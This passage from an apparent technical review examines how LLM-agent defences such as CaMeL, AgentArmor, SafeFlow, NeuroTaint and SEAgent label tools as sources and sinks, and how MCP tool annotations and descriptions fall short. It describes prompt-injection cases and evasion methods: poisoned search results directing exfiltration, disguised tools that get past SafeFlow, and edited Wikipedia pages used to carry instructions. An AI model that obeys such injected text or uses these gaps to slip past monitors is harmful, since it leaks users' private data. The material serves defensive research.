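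The most basic problem with inferring entries from logs is that a log doesn't show which earlier result influenced a later call, because the model may rewrite a value before passing it on. Assuming that every result affects every later call would miss no real connections, but it would be uninformative. A run of ten calls would then contain 120 ordered triples, and almost any tool could appear as the source, sanitiser or sink. A tracker such as NeuroTaint could remove many of the false connections, but its mistakes would carry over into the catalogue.

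Agents also lack a clear equivalent of sanitisers, on which both Merlin and Seldon depend. Web developers routinely clean input before putting it in a database query, so an analysis can find dangerous functions by looking for that step. An agent usually passes text from a web page to its next action without one. A request for the user's approval might serve as a substitute, since users or developers presumably want to review calls that can do harm. But if the application asks for approval only when a tool is already on its list, a system that learns from the approvals will miss the same tools as the list.

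Logs are also harder to collect than public code. They may contain the private documents and messages that the catalogue is meant to protect, so companies have good reason not to pool them. A single company's logs may include few examples of a rare tool, and a newly added tool has none. If a server changes what a tool does without changing its name, the old examples may support the wrong label.

For a new remote tool, the developer typically has only its name, description, input schema and perhaps some annotations. A language model can label a tool from these alone, as IRIS does with library methods. But the evidence from IRIS concerns established Java libraries and code vulnerabilities. A tool's description also comes from whoever runs the server, who may be careless or hostile.

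## Who writes the source and sink lists of today's agent systems?

Developers write most source and sink lists by hand. Researchers have proposed ways to reduce this work, to generate labels from tool descriptions, or to limit the damage when an entry is missing. They evaluate these methods by counting blocked attacks, completed tasks or detected flows, but don't check the lists against a full inventory of tools for missing entries.

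### FIDES and CaMeL take the labels as given

Costa and colleagues built FIDES to control the flow of information in agents. It labels data, carries the labels through the planner that chooses the next tool call, and applies fixed policies to decide whether the call may run. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside content, so injected text can't add steps to it. Policies on the tools govern what data each step may use.

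Both designs take the labels on data and the policies on tools as inputs. If a developer labels a payroll folder as public, the system will let the folder's contents out, however carefully it tracks them. Kolluri and colleagues state the same condition for their own tracker.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared CaMeL with other defences in *AGENTARMOR*. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel, whose test cases hide an attacker's instructions in the data that tools return. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 41% without a defence to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 73% to 48%. The absence of successful attacks shows that the labels were good enough for AgentDojo's tools, although a wrong label would affect this result only if one of the benchmark's attacks exploited it.

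### Seven labels and a wrapper

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) replaces a long list of tools with seven labels. Two mark protected sources: sensitive reads and access to credentials. Four mark sinks: sending data outside, running privileged commands, running code and writing destructively. The seventh marks attempts to override the instructions that steer the agents. SafeFlow works on teams of agents, where one agent may read a secret, a second rewrite it and a third send it, though no single step looks suspicious.

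SafeFlow labels sources mainly from the wording of the request. It uses word patterns, tool metadata and a language model to label "Read the ssh config, extract the token, and email it to me" as a sensitive read, an access to credentials and an external send. It prepares the email but checks the whole path before sending it, and in this case it blocks the message. Labelling the request helps with tools such as file readers, whose output is only sometimes sensitive. But if the wording doesn't reveal that a file is sensitive, SafeFlow may never mark it.

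Sink labels still depend on a list of tools, which developers keep in a wrapper around the tools. The wrapper maps email, upload and webhook calls to "send" and shell and interpreter calls to "exec", and SafeFlow adds the matching sink label. The wrapper holds any call it has no mapping for until someone registers or reviews it. It also holds a browser's form submission unless a record shows that submitting the form has no side effect.

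Before using SafeFlow in a new domain, developers must define any labels the domain needs. For each label, they specify the text patterns that count as evidence, the tools it applies to, how far it spreads, and a rule for blocking or releasing an action. The set of labels stays fixed while the agents run, and SafeFlow rejects any label outside it.

Dai and colleagues measured how much the choice of labels matters by running the same tasks with four versions of the policy.

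| Labels in the policy | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.1% | 5.4% |
| 7 (default) | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 6.1% |
| 14 | 8.9% | 7.4% |

The 14-label version adds sinks for payments, changes to access rights and public posts, along with sources such as data that could re-identify a person. Going from seven labels to 14 would cut successful attacks on the 440 harmful tasks from 56 to about 39. The default set therefore had gaps, even on the benchmarks its developers chose. The test doesn't show how many gaps remain at 14 labels, because it varies the number of categories and not the mapping from tools to categories.

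A separate test suggests that the mapping is a weak point. Dai and colleagues tried three ways of evading SafeFlow, and disguising the tool or its target worked best, succeeding in 24.5% of cases. SafeFlow reconstructed only 72.5% of the paths from source to sink against this method, compared with 81.6% and 85.9% against the other two.

### A registry filled from tool descriptions

Wang and colleagues at ByteDance developed AgentArmor, which relies on a registry with an entry for each tool. An entry describes the tool's inputs and outputs, including effects that don't appear in the agent's log. For example, the entry for `git_clone` records that the tool creates a local folder from a web address. Each item also has a confidentiality level and an integrity level (how far the system can trust it), both rated low, medium or high.

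Developers can write entries themselves, but AgentArmor can also generate them from tool descriptions before the agent starts:

1. It extracts the name, type and description of each parameter.
2. It decides whether a parameter contains data or only points to it, as a file path does, and whether the tool reads or writes that data.
3. It works out which inputs the tool's output depends on.
4. It rates the tool's risk from its origin, whether it reads or writes, and how it could leak data or do damage.

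A language model can label unfamiliar tools as they appear during a run. A tool's origin determines the labels for its output.

| Origin of the tool | Integrity of its output | Confidentiality of its output |
|---|---|---|
| External, public | low | low |
| External, official | medium | low |
| Internal, public | medium | high |
| Internal, trusted | high | high |

Origin is a poor guide to some common tools. Applied literally, the table gives low confidentiality to an externally hosted mailbox, although the messages are private. It gives high integrity to a trusted internal database of support tickets, although customers write the tickets and could hide instructions in them. A worked example by Wang and colleagues instead gives email content low integrity and medium confidentiality, which matches AgentArmor's defaults for data but no row of the table.

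AgentArmor's default labels protect integrity better than confidentiality. A tool's output gets low integrity and medium confidentiality, and its parameters get high integrity and medium confidentiality. Data may flow only to places with equal or higher confidentiality and equal or lower integrity, so passing one tool's output to another breaks the integrity rule but satisfies the confidentiality rule. If two tools have only default labels, only the integrity check can stop a leak between them. Strictly applied, that check would also stop an agent from looking up a colleague's address and writing to it, so the registry presumably relaxes it for many tools.

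On AgentDojo, AgentArmor cut the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, and the agent completed 72% of ordinary tasks, one percentage point less than with no defence. Wang and colleagues traced most of the remaining failures to requests that told the agent to follow instructions in a file, rather than to bad labels. They did not report how many of the generated labels were correct. They also assumed that tools behave as specified, which leaves open whether a tool's description is a reliable basis for labelling it.

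### Distrusting destinations that nobody has listed

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software layer between an agent and the files, programs and services it uses. The operator of the system, called the host, keeps a registry of sinks, in which each rule gives a destination a trust level and the highest sensitivity of data it may receive. A destination without a rule counts as untrusted and can receive only data of "normal" sensitivity or below. The agent can't override the registry by claiming in a tool call that an address is trusted.

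With this default, forgetting to list a destination causes a refusal, which someone is likely to notice, instead of a silent leak. But the default doesn't protect against a missing source label. If a confidential file has no label above "normal", the agent can send it to any destination it is otherwise allowed to use.

Developers must also declare whether each operation brings data in, sends data out or does both. Agent libOS checks destinations only for operations declared to send data. If a developer declared web search as incoming only, Agent libOS would not check the queries, and an agent could leak a secret by searching for it.

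For MCP tools, the host must register each server and tool before an agent can call it. The registration records what effects the tool has and whether they are reversible. This prevents agents from calling unlisted tools, but the host must label each tool individually.

Zhang tested the system on 33 scripted tasks, each with a list of allowed and forbidden effects. All 119 effects that occurred were authorised, and the system refused none of the 119 allowed attempts. Simpler designs that lacked some of these protections did much worse. A plain wrapper around the tools let through 20 unauthorised effects out of 29. Because the tasks declare the relevant effects in advance, the test can't reveal a kind of effect that nobody thought to declare. Zhang cautions that the results don't estimate the risk from agents in open use.

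### NeuroTaint's 39 tool names

Cai and colleagues published the complete list of 21 sources and 18 sinks that they used to test NeuroTaint on 20 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents.

| List | Family | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Web search | `tavily_search`, `web_search`, `web_search_tool`, `SerperDevTool` |
| Sources | Document retrieval | `scrape_url`, `document_search`, `retrieve_document`, `retrieve_documents` |
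| Sources | Memory | `store_document`, `store_in_memory`, `memory_recall` |
| Sources | Trusted or internal | `internal_kb_search`, `internal_file_read`, `internal_kb` |
| Sources | Specific to a framework | `search_docs`, `knowledge_search`, `search_tool`, `research_search` |
| Sources | Browser | `web_browse`, `browser_open`, `browser_extract` |
| Sinks | Running code | `execute_code`, `execute_python`, `execute_setup`, `python_repl_tool`, `PythonInterpreter` |
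| Sinks | Web requests and uploads | `http_exfil`, `data_archive_api`, `webhook_post`, `cloud_storage_upload` |
| Sinks | Email | `send_email` |
| Sinks | Writing files | `write_report`, `FileWriterTool` |
| Sinks | Business tools | `slack_post_message`, `ticket_create`, `calendar_create_event`, `notebook_publish`, `git_push_changes`, `crm_update_lead` |

NeuroTaint reads its sources and sinks from a policy file and matches them by tool name. It comes with a default policy for common high-risk tools, and developers can add their own. If a tool's name is not in the file, NeuroTaint treats the tool as neither a source nor a sink and raises no alarm about it.

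Tool names often don't carry over from one agent to another. The list needs both `retrieve_document` and `retrieve_documents`, and both `web_search` and `web_search_tool`. The sample policy file that Cai and colleagues print has three sources and three sinks, but only `web_search`, `send_email` and `execute_code` also appear among the 39 names. The tool for reading memory is `memory_retrieve` in the sample file and `memory_recall` in the longer list. A policy with only one of those names would miss the tool in an agent that uses the other. Conversely, a general name like `search_tool` could refer to a public search engine in one agent and a confidential archive in another.

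Two of the three memory tools, `store_document` and `store_in_memory`, write to memory, so it is odd that they are listed as sources. Cai and colleagues define a source by what a tool returns, and a tool that saves a note would normally return little more than a confirmation. The choice makes more sense given how NeuroTaint follows data between sessions. In one example, an agent saves a confidential forecast and uses it in a report days later, and NeuroTaint traces the report back to the save. But the forecast entered the agent's context earlier, through whatever tool read the document. Treating every save as a source also marks harmless notes that the user dictated. Neither tool is listed as a sink, although planting false information in an agent's memory is a known attack.

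In the sink name `http_exfil`, "exfil" is short for "exfiltration", the theft of data. In one scenario, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to send the agent's findings to an attacker's address through this tool. The tool gives the benchmark a clear target, but a real product is unlikely to offer one with that name. Attackers would have to use an ordinary web request, and the list can't show whether a developer would have recognised that as a sink.

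The sink list also omits tools for deleting data, making payments and submitting web forms, although two of the frameworks, browser-use and Skyvern, exist to operate websites. No tool is on both lists, so a search query never counts as a way for data to leave the system. The 21 sources include no tool for reading email, even though malicious email is one of the paper's main examples of an attack.

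### What agent TaintBench measures

Cai and colleagues built agent TaintBench from 400 scenarios, 20 for each framework. In half of the scenarios, content from a listed source should reach a listed sink or influence the decision to use it. In the other half, a source and a sink may both appear, but nothing should pass between them. The benchmark tests only whether a flow exists, not whether it does harm. Two of the authors reviewed every scenario template before the tests.

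Cai and colleagues gave NeuroTaint and FIDES the same lists of sources and sinks. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted an alarm if it occurred in at least three runs.

| System | Flows found | Flows missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 13 | 16 | 92.1% | 93.5% | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 92 | 106 | 50.5% | 54.0% | 0.522 |

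F1 combines precision P and recall R in a single score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A program that raised an alarm on every scenario would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.667. FIDES had a lower F1, which needs explaining.

According to Cai and colleagues, FIDES treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow, without checking whether any content passed along it. This explains its false alarms. The approach is reasonable for preventing attacks, but it is a poor way to identify which flows took place.

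FIDES missed 67 of the 170 flows outside the category for separate sessions or agents. These misses are harder to explain, because if FIDES had the same lists and flagged any path between listed tools, it should have caught nearly every flow within a single session. Six of the misses were among the 15 simplest cases, in which a marker reaches the sink unchanged. Cai and colleagues attribute the misses to rewritten text, delayed reuse and indirect influence, but none of these applies to an exact copy.

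FIDES also raised no alarms, true or false, on Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use or Skyvern. The last three are the only frameworks whose sources include the browser family. FIDES may have failed to recognise some tool names or receive some events, so part of its low score may reflect the test setup rather than its tracking method. Those four frameworks account for 40 of the 92 flows it missed. Without them, its recall would be 67.5% and its F1 about 0.58, still far below NeuroTaint's.

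NeuroTaint's F1 score is within 0.001 of the other system's on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour. Its large advantage appears only on the benchmark that its developers designed around the flows it tracks.

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 harmless scenarios where the output merely shared a topic with the source. A research agent writes about the topics it has just read about, so false alarms could be more common in ordinary use than the overall precision suggests.

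The results also depend on the model that runs the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues think stronger models block some attacks before they reach a sink. Because the benchmark's labels describe the intended scenario, a flow that the model prevents can still count as one that NeuroTaint missed.

### Ten scenarios with trusted or unlabelled sources

The "Trusted-source / unlabeled-surface" family in agent TaintBench contains ten scenarios, all with a genuine flow. NeuroTaint found all ten and FIDES found one. At first sight, NeuroTaint seems able to make up for missing labels.

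The rest of the evaluation doesn't support that reading. NeuroTaint begins tracking when a listed source returns data. If a source is missing from the list, NeuroTaint has no marked text to compare with the sink's arguments and no source to remove when it tests for indirect influence. If it found the ten flows the way its published design describes, its list must have included each flow's source or a later step, such as saving to memory.

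The catalogue supports the same reading, since it lists `internal_kb_search` and `internal_file_read` as sources under the heading "trusted or internal". The family therefore more likely tests content that arrives through a tool that seems trustworthy. Cai and colleagues group this family with flows that a tracker has to recognise by meaning because the wording has changed.

It is unclear why FIDES missed nine flows. It may have treated an internal source as trusted and therefore harmless, which would be a problem with the trust label rather than a missing entry. It may also have missed them for the same unexplained reason as the exact copies. Cai and colleagues don't describe the family beyond its name and category.

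The sample is small, so finding ten out of ten is compatible with a true recall as low as about 69%, even if the scenarios are independent. They may not be, because the benchmark adapts a common set of templates to each framework.

### When the benchmark supplies the list

Agent TaintBench defines the tools, decides which of them are sources and sinks, and gives those decisions to the systems under test. Its recall is therefore the share of flows found when both ends are already on the list. In use, a tracker also misses flows with an unlisted end:

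share of flows found = share with both ends listed × recall on those flows

If a developer's catalogue lists both the source and the sink for 72% of flows, a tracker with NeuroTaint's recall of 93.5% would find about 67% of all flows (0.72 × 0.935). Perfect tracking would raise that only to 72%.

SafeFlow's results have a similar limit. Before testing, Dai and colleagues adapted the policy to each of their four benchmarks by connecting the benchmark's tools and evidence to the labels. They recommend preparing for a new domain in the same way, but the 12.7% attack success rate they report is for systems where someone has already done this work.

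Luo and colleagues avoided this limit on Android by changing only the list and not the analyser. An equivalent test of NeuroTaint would replace the benchmark's 39 names with the software's default policy. The difference in recall would show how much of the 93.5% depends on having the right list.

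## Can a tool's own description show whether it is sensitive?

Labels for a remote MCP tool usually have to come from its name, description and input schema. Such labels, like those in AgentArmor's generated registry, can be wrong because the text has too little detail to show the tool's role or because it is false. In a recent test, a language model recognised the main action of nine in ten tools but did worse at judging whether a tool handles private data. In a large survey of server code, about one in nine tool descriptions did not match the code.

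### Labels from names, descriptions and schemas

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and chose 120 for a test, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled all 120 independently, using only the name, description and input schema. They labelled each tool on three points:

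- **Action type:** whether the tool reads, creates, modifies, deletes, sends, spends, runs code, controls a physical device, handles credentials or does something else. A tool can have several action labels.
- **Data sensitivity:** whether it handles health, credential, financial, location or personal-communication data.
- **External effect:** whether it affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world.

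These labels cover most of what a catalogue needs. Sending suggests an external sink, while deleting, spending and running code suggest consequential sinks. Data sensitivity helps identify private sources, but it also applies to a payment tool that takes card details and returns only a receipt. No label marks untrusted sources, because Yan was designing permission rules for users, not tracking injected instructions. A web search is therefore labelled a search whether or not an attacker could have written the results.

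The three people agreed closely, with chance-corrected scores of 0.88 for action type and 0.89 for the other two points. The students who labelled Android methods agreed far less about sources, perhaps because they had to judge whether data was private in general. Yan's labellers chose from named kinds of data, such as health or financial records.

Yan then gave the same category definitions to a language model, Claude Sonnet 5. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the instructions, then tested the model on the other 100.

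| Label | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| Complete set of actions | 69.0% |
| Main action | 90.0% |
| Data sensitivity | 77.8% |
| External effect | 86.9% |

The model did worse on data sensitivity, which a list of private sources depends on, than on the main action or external effect. The test set was harder than an ordinary collection of tools, so these figures may understate how well the model would do on one. The figures measure agreement with people who read the same descriptions. If a description left out an upload to another company, both the people and the model could miss it and still agree.

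### What simpler methods miss

Yan compared the model with three cheaper methods, this time on all 120 tools and for action labels only.

| Method | Complete set of actions | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Permission levels (read, write or admin) | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Labels copied from the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

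The comparison slightly favours the language model, because the 120 tools include the 20 that Yan used to refine its instructions. The totals imply that it got the complete set right for 18 of those 20, compared with 69 of the other 100.

Keyword matching did fairly well on the main action, matching the human label for 94 tools, compared with 108 for the model. It did much worse on complete sets of labels, with 52 correct compared with the model's 87. A missing secondary label can hide a leak. For example, a keyword rule might label `export_report` only as a tool that creates a file and miss a line in its description about emailing the file to subscribers.

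The permission-level method sorts a tool into read, write or admin, then labels it with every action at that level. Because each level groups very different actions, the set was rarely right. Copying labels from the most similar tool failed even on the main action. Tools with similar descriptions can do very different things. For example, the descriptions of a tool that creates a calendar event and one that deletes it may differ by a single word.

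### Errors that let a dangerous tool through

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Yan simulated a rule forbidding each type of action. Using the model's labels, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped (a recall of 86%) and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

As with SuSi and CoDoC, precision would depend on how common each action is. If 5% of an agent's tools could delete data and the same error rates applied, the model would correctly list 4.3% of all tools as deletion tools and wrongly list another 3.8%, so nearly half the list would be wrong.

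Yan's system can ask the user when the model gives a label a low confidence score. This reduced the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that the system interrupted from 4% to 7%. The improvement was small because the model usually gave high scores, even to wrong labels, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

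Repeating the classification gave a better warning of unreliable labels. Yan chose ten difficult tools and ten clear ones and had the model label each of them ten times. The action label changed between runs for five of the difficult tools, and the external-effect label changed for five. The clear tools' labels never changed. A developer could therefore run the model several times and review any tool whose labels change. Yan's system instead stores the labels when it first discovers a tool, so a wrong first label could remain in use.

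Asking the user for approval also protects less than blocking a call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends keeping a person in the loop, but people often approve actions they never requested. In Yan's main experiment, 35 participants set their own rules and then supervised a simulated assistant. When the assistant followed those rules and asked about an action outside the assigned task, participants approved it in 133 of 199 cases. The actions had no real consequences, so people may be more careful with their own money and messages.

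Yan concluded that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own, and did not test it on deliberately misleading names or descriptions. The classifier also isn't given the arguments of a call, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of a general-purpose tool from a risky one.

### Why SEAgent's agreement looks higher

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement between a language model and people. The paper presents SEAgent, which gives every tool five labels and checks tool calls against rules that use those labels. The researchers had OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators separately label 80 tools from the InjecAgent benchmark, then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa.

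| Attribute | Possible labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Object the tool acts on | local, external, physical | 1.0000 |
| Type of action | read, write, execute | 0.8884 |
| Sensitivity: harm the action could do | low, moderate, high | 0.7670 |
| Privacy of the output | general, personal | 0.8723 |
| Integrity of the output | trusted, unfiltered | 0.9217 |
| Overall | | 0.9456 |

The overall kappa is higher than the average of the five attributes, which is 0.89. Ji and colleagues give no formula for the overall figure, but it is about what they would get by pooling all 400 labels. Suppose the model and the people agree on 95% of labels, and would agree on 50% by chance if each attribute were treated separately. Kappa would then be

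(0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90.

In a pooled calculation, two randomly chosen labels belong to the same attribute only a fifth of the time, and labels from different attributes can never match. Chance agreement therefore falls to 10%, and kappa rises without any change in the labels:

(0.95 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.94.

On this reading, the model and the people disagreed on about 20 of the 400 labels. Those disagreements could affect up to a quarter of the 80 tools, so the result is closer to Yan's than it first appears.

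Yan's task was also harder. SEAgent's labellers picked one of two or three values for each attribute, while Yan's model had to pick every applicable action from a longer list. Yan also chose many tools because they were ambiguous.

Ji and colleagues also gave their labellers a specification of each tool's output, which helps show whether the tool returns private data. MCP tools often lack such a specification. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers and found that only 234 had an output schema.

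SEAgent's two lowest scores were for sensitivity and privacy, the labels that most directly indicate whether a tool is dangerous or returns private data. In one disagreement, the people rated the sensitivity of `WebBrowserNavigateTo` as moderate and the model rated it as low. This tool opens a web page and could take a user to a phishing site. SEAgent's main rule against injected instructions applies only to tools of moderate or high sensitivity, so the model's label would have exempted it.

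SEAgent blocked every attack in tests on InjecAgent and AgentDojo. But for InjecAgent, Ji and colleagues used the human label wherever it differed from the model's, so that test does not measure how many attacks would succeed with the model's labels alone.

Some labels depend on how much risk a developer should accept, which a tool's description can't settle. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which SEAgent's catalogue listed as unfiltered. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted in real use. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then use an article to pass instructions to the agent.

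A note-reading tool poses a similar difficulty. SEAgent's instructions to the labelling model use `read_a_note` as a worked example and label its output "general", meaning not personal. But another example in SEAgent's prompts has a note about a meeting with someone called Jim, and the labelling criteria count schedules as personal information.

### Four hints and their defaults

Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has included four annotations that let a server's developer describe some of a tool's behaviour in a standard form. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the MCP blog, explains them.

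| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not change its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may delete or overwrite something | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool interacts with outside people, services or content | true |

By default, a client (the application that runs the agent) should treat a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data and contact the outside world. A client may rely on an annotation only if it comes from a trusted server.

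The annotations only roughly match the roles in a catalogue. `destructiveHint` identifies some consequential sinks, but a payment or an email may be consequential without deleting anything. `openWorldHint` covers both untrusted sources and external sinks. According to MCP Blog (2026), a website about the protocol, the hint applies to web search but not to a local memory tool. Its meaning also depends on where the server runs. Hungerford and colleagues point out that "external" might mean outside the company network or anywhere beyond the user's machine.

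No annotation marks private data, so the cautious defaults protect only part of the catalogue. If a developer leaves a payroll tool unannotated, a client will treat it as a tool that may alter records, but will have no standard indication that the records are confidential.

Treating `readOnlyHint` as a mark of safety can also cause leaks. A client might reasonably let read-only tools run without asking the user. Those tools would include web search, which normally changes nothing but is still an external sink.

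### How many tools have annotations

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) measured how many tools in public use have annotations. Afsar randomly chose 400 servers from the official MCP registry that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Afsar launched each server once, without repairing it or supplying any passwords. The 195 servers that started offered 2,766 tools in total.

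Of these tools, 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. Developers almost always made the choice for a whole server. They annotated every tool on 72 servers and none on 122, and the remaining server had no tools. In an earlier, hand-picked collection of reference servers and popular community servers, 41.5% of tools lacked annotations. Afsar concludes that studies of hand-picked servers make annotations seem more common than they are.

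That conclusion is less certain than it might seem from the number of tools. Only 16 servers in the hand-picked collection started, and because each server annotates all of its tools or none, a few large servers can change the result considerably. One server in the random sample had 300 tools, so the 58.8% figure would have moved by almost 11 percentage points if its developer had made the opposite choice about annotation.

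The popular servers that Shi, Fu and colleagues examined had even fewer annotations than Afsar's random sample. Only 325 of their 1,856 tools (17.5%) used the annotations field. Even the protocol's "Everything" server, an example for developers to learn from, had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026. In *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, the contributor olaservo (2026) proposed adding them to the rest.

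Clients that strictly followed the defaults would have to treat most tools in either sample as potentially destructive, including calculators and weather forecasts. Hungerford and colleagues report that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. A lenient client produces fewer needless prompts but loses the protection the defaults were meant to provide.

Written descriptions are much more common than annotations, but most are short. Shi, Fu and colleagues found that 65% of descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% mentioned security restrictions or possible misuse. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 3,093 of 10,831 servers lacked descriptions of return values, the information a labeller most needs to recognise a source. Repeated tool names also affected 73% of servers, so it is risky for a tracker such as NeuroTaint to look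 tools up by name alone.

### How often the description and the code disagree

A detailed description is useful for labelling only if it is accurate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers written in Python. They counted a tool as inconsistent if its described function F differed from its actual function, or if its code had effects E that the description did not disclose:

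F(described) ≠ F(actual), or E(actual) ⊈ E(described).

Their program, DCIChecker, compares the two in four steps:

1. It finds each tool in the server's code and extracts its name, description and input schema.
2. It collects the function that runs the tool and the other functions in the project that it calls, up to three levels deep. It also picks out sensitive operations, such as network requests, with their arguments where possible.
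3. It asks a language model whether the description and code are consistent, then asks separately whether they are inconsistent.
4. If the two answers differ, including on the type of inconsistency, it asks the model to compare the reasons for each and decide.

DCIChecker found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93% of the total. Another 2,170 tools had no description to check, so the rate among tools with a description was 11.2%. It found at least one inconsistent tool on 775 of the servers (35%).

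Missing descriptions may be less common outside this sample, since all but seven of the tools in Afsar's study had a description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that some Python developers don't realise that the standard software kit takes a tool's description from a comment in the code. If they leave out the comment, the tool has no description.

The examples they found would lead to several kinds of catalogue error.

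| Description | What the code does | Likely error in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a message | adds a secret key from the server to the reply | private source missing |
| Converts a local PDF to text | uploads the PDF to an outside service | external sink missing |
| Runs database queries "safely" on a salary database | runs any command, including ones that change the data | consequential sink missing |
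| Submits a financial order after the user approves it | submits the order without asking | sink listed, but its safeguard doesn't exist |

Reading more carefully would not correct the PDF entry, because the conversion is described as local. A careful labeller would be more likely to get it wrong than someone who assumed that any conversion tool might use an online service.

Many inconsistencies don't affect a tool's role, so the 9.93% figure is not the error rate of a catalogue built from descriptions. In the most common kind, which made up 35.4% of cases, the description overstated what the code could do. A tool described as searching both local and cloud files, but which only searches local ones, might get an unnecessary label, which is safer than a missing one. Other descriptions were vague, such as "Process some data."

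Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the cases, or about 470 tools. These effects included changing files or settings, sending data elsewhere, and using a lot of computing resources, though the last matters less for a catalogue. Some tools had more than one type of inconsistency, but Shi, Zhang and colleagues counted each tool only under its main type, so more than 470 tools could have a hidden effect. For instance, they classified the PDF converter both as claiming too much and as leaking data.

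Errors tended to occur on the same servers. The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8% of the total but accounted for 60% of the cases. A developer who finds one false description therefore has good reason to check the server's other tools.

Most of these mismatches could arise without an attacker. Developers may change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature before they build it. They also have a reason to make descriptions appealing, because an agent's model uses them to choose between tools. When Wang, Li and colleagues compared equivalent servers, the one whose description met their quality standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Their standard requires accuracy, but a model choosing between tools doesn't see the code, so it can't check whether a description is accurate.

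### How far to trust the inconsistency count

To validate DCIChecker, Shi, Zhang and colleagues sampled 200 tools it had judged consistent and 200 it had judged inconsistent. Two of the researchers checked each tool by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed inconsistencies, which gives a precision of 96% and a recall of 97.5%.

The precision should carry over to the full survey, but the recall is too high because half the sample came from tools that DCIChecker had already flagged. In the survey itself, it judged about 15,120 described tools consistent. If it was wrong about 2.5% of them, as in the sample, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools. About 1,830 of its 1,907 alarms were correct, so its recall on the whole collection would be

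1,830 / (1,830 + 380) ≈ 83%.

This estimate is based on only five missed cases, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the estimated share of described tools that are inconsistent from the reported 11.2% to about 13%.

DCIChecker's results depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the description and code were consistent, DCIChecker found 47% of the inconsistent tools in the hand-checked sample. When it was only whether they were inconsistent, DCIChecker found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. A developer who uses a language model to label tools could face the same bias, since asking whether a tool is safe may produce a different catalogue from asking what harm it could do.

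DCIChecker needs the server's source code, so it can't check a tool whose owner keeps the code private, and its results apply only to the version it examined.

### Proposals to label private and untrusted data

MCP's developers have proposed annotations that would come closer to a full catalogue. Hungerford and colleagues list five open proposals, including `secretHint`, `unsafeOutputHint` and a broader set called Trust and Sensitivity Annotations, or SEP-1913. Developers at GitHub and OpenAI wrote SEP-1913 after finding gaps while using MCP in their own products.

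According to kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, an early software kit for SEP-1913 lets a server declare whether data is medical, personal, financial or a credential, where inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome of a call could be. Those declarations would help identify private sources, external sinks and consequential sinks.

SEP-1913 was a draft in March 2026, and the Model Context Protocol page for the group that studies annotations still lists it as a draft. The group can recommend changes but cannot make them binding, and annotations on resources such as individual files are mostly outside its scope. Its agenda includes whether to annotate the result of a call as well as the tool. Annotating results would suit tools that read files, because their output is only sometimes confidential.

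Organisations that run both the server and the client can already label their own tools as sensitive. MCP allows custom fields in a part of a tool's definition called `_meta`, so a company could record there that its payroll tool returns confidential data. Clients made by others would ignore the field unless they were written to read it.

### Is an untrusted hint any use?

New annotations would still come from whoever runs the server. An operator can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original discussion how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The protocol's developers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to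 give it.

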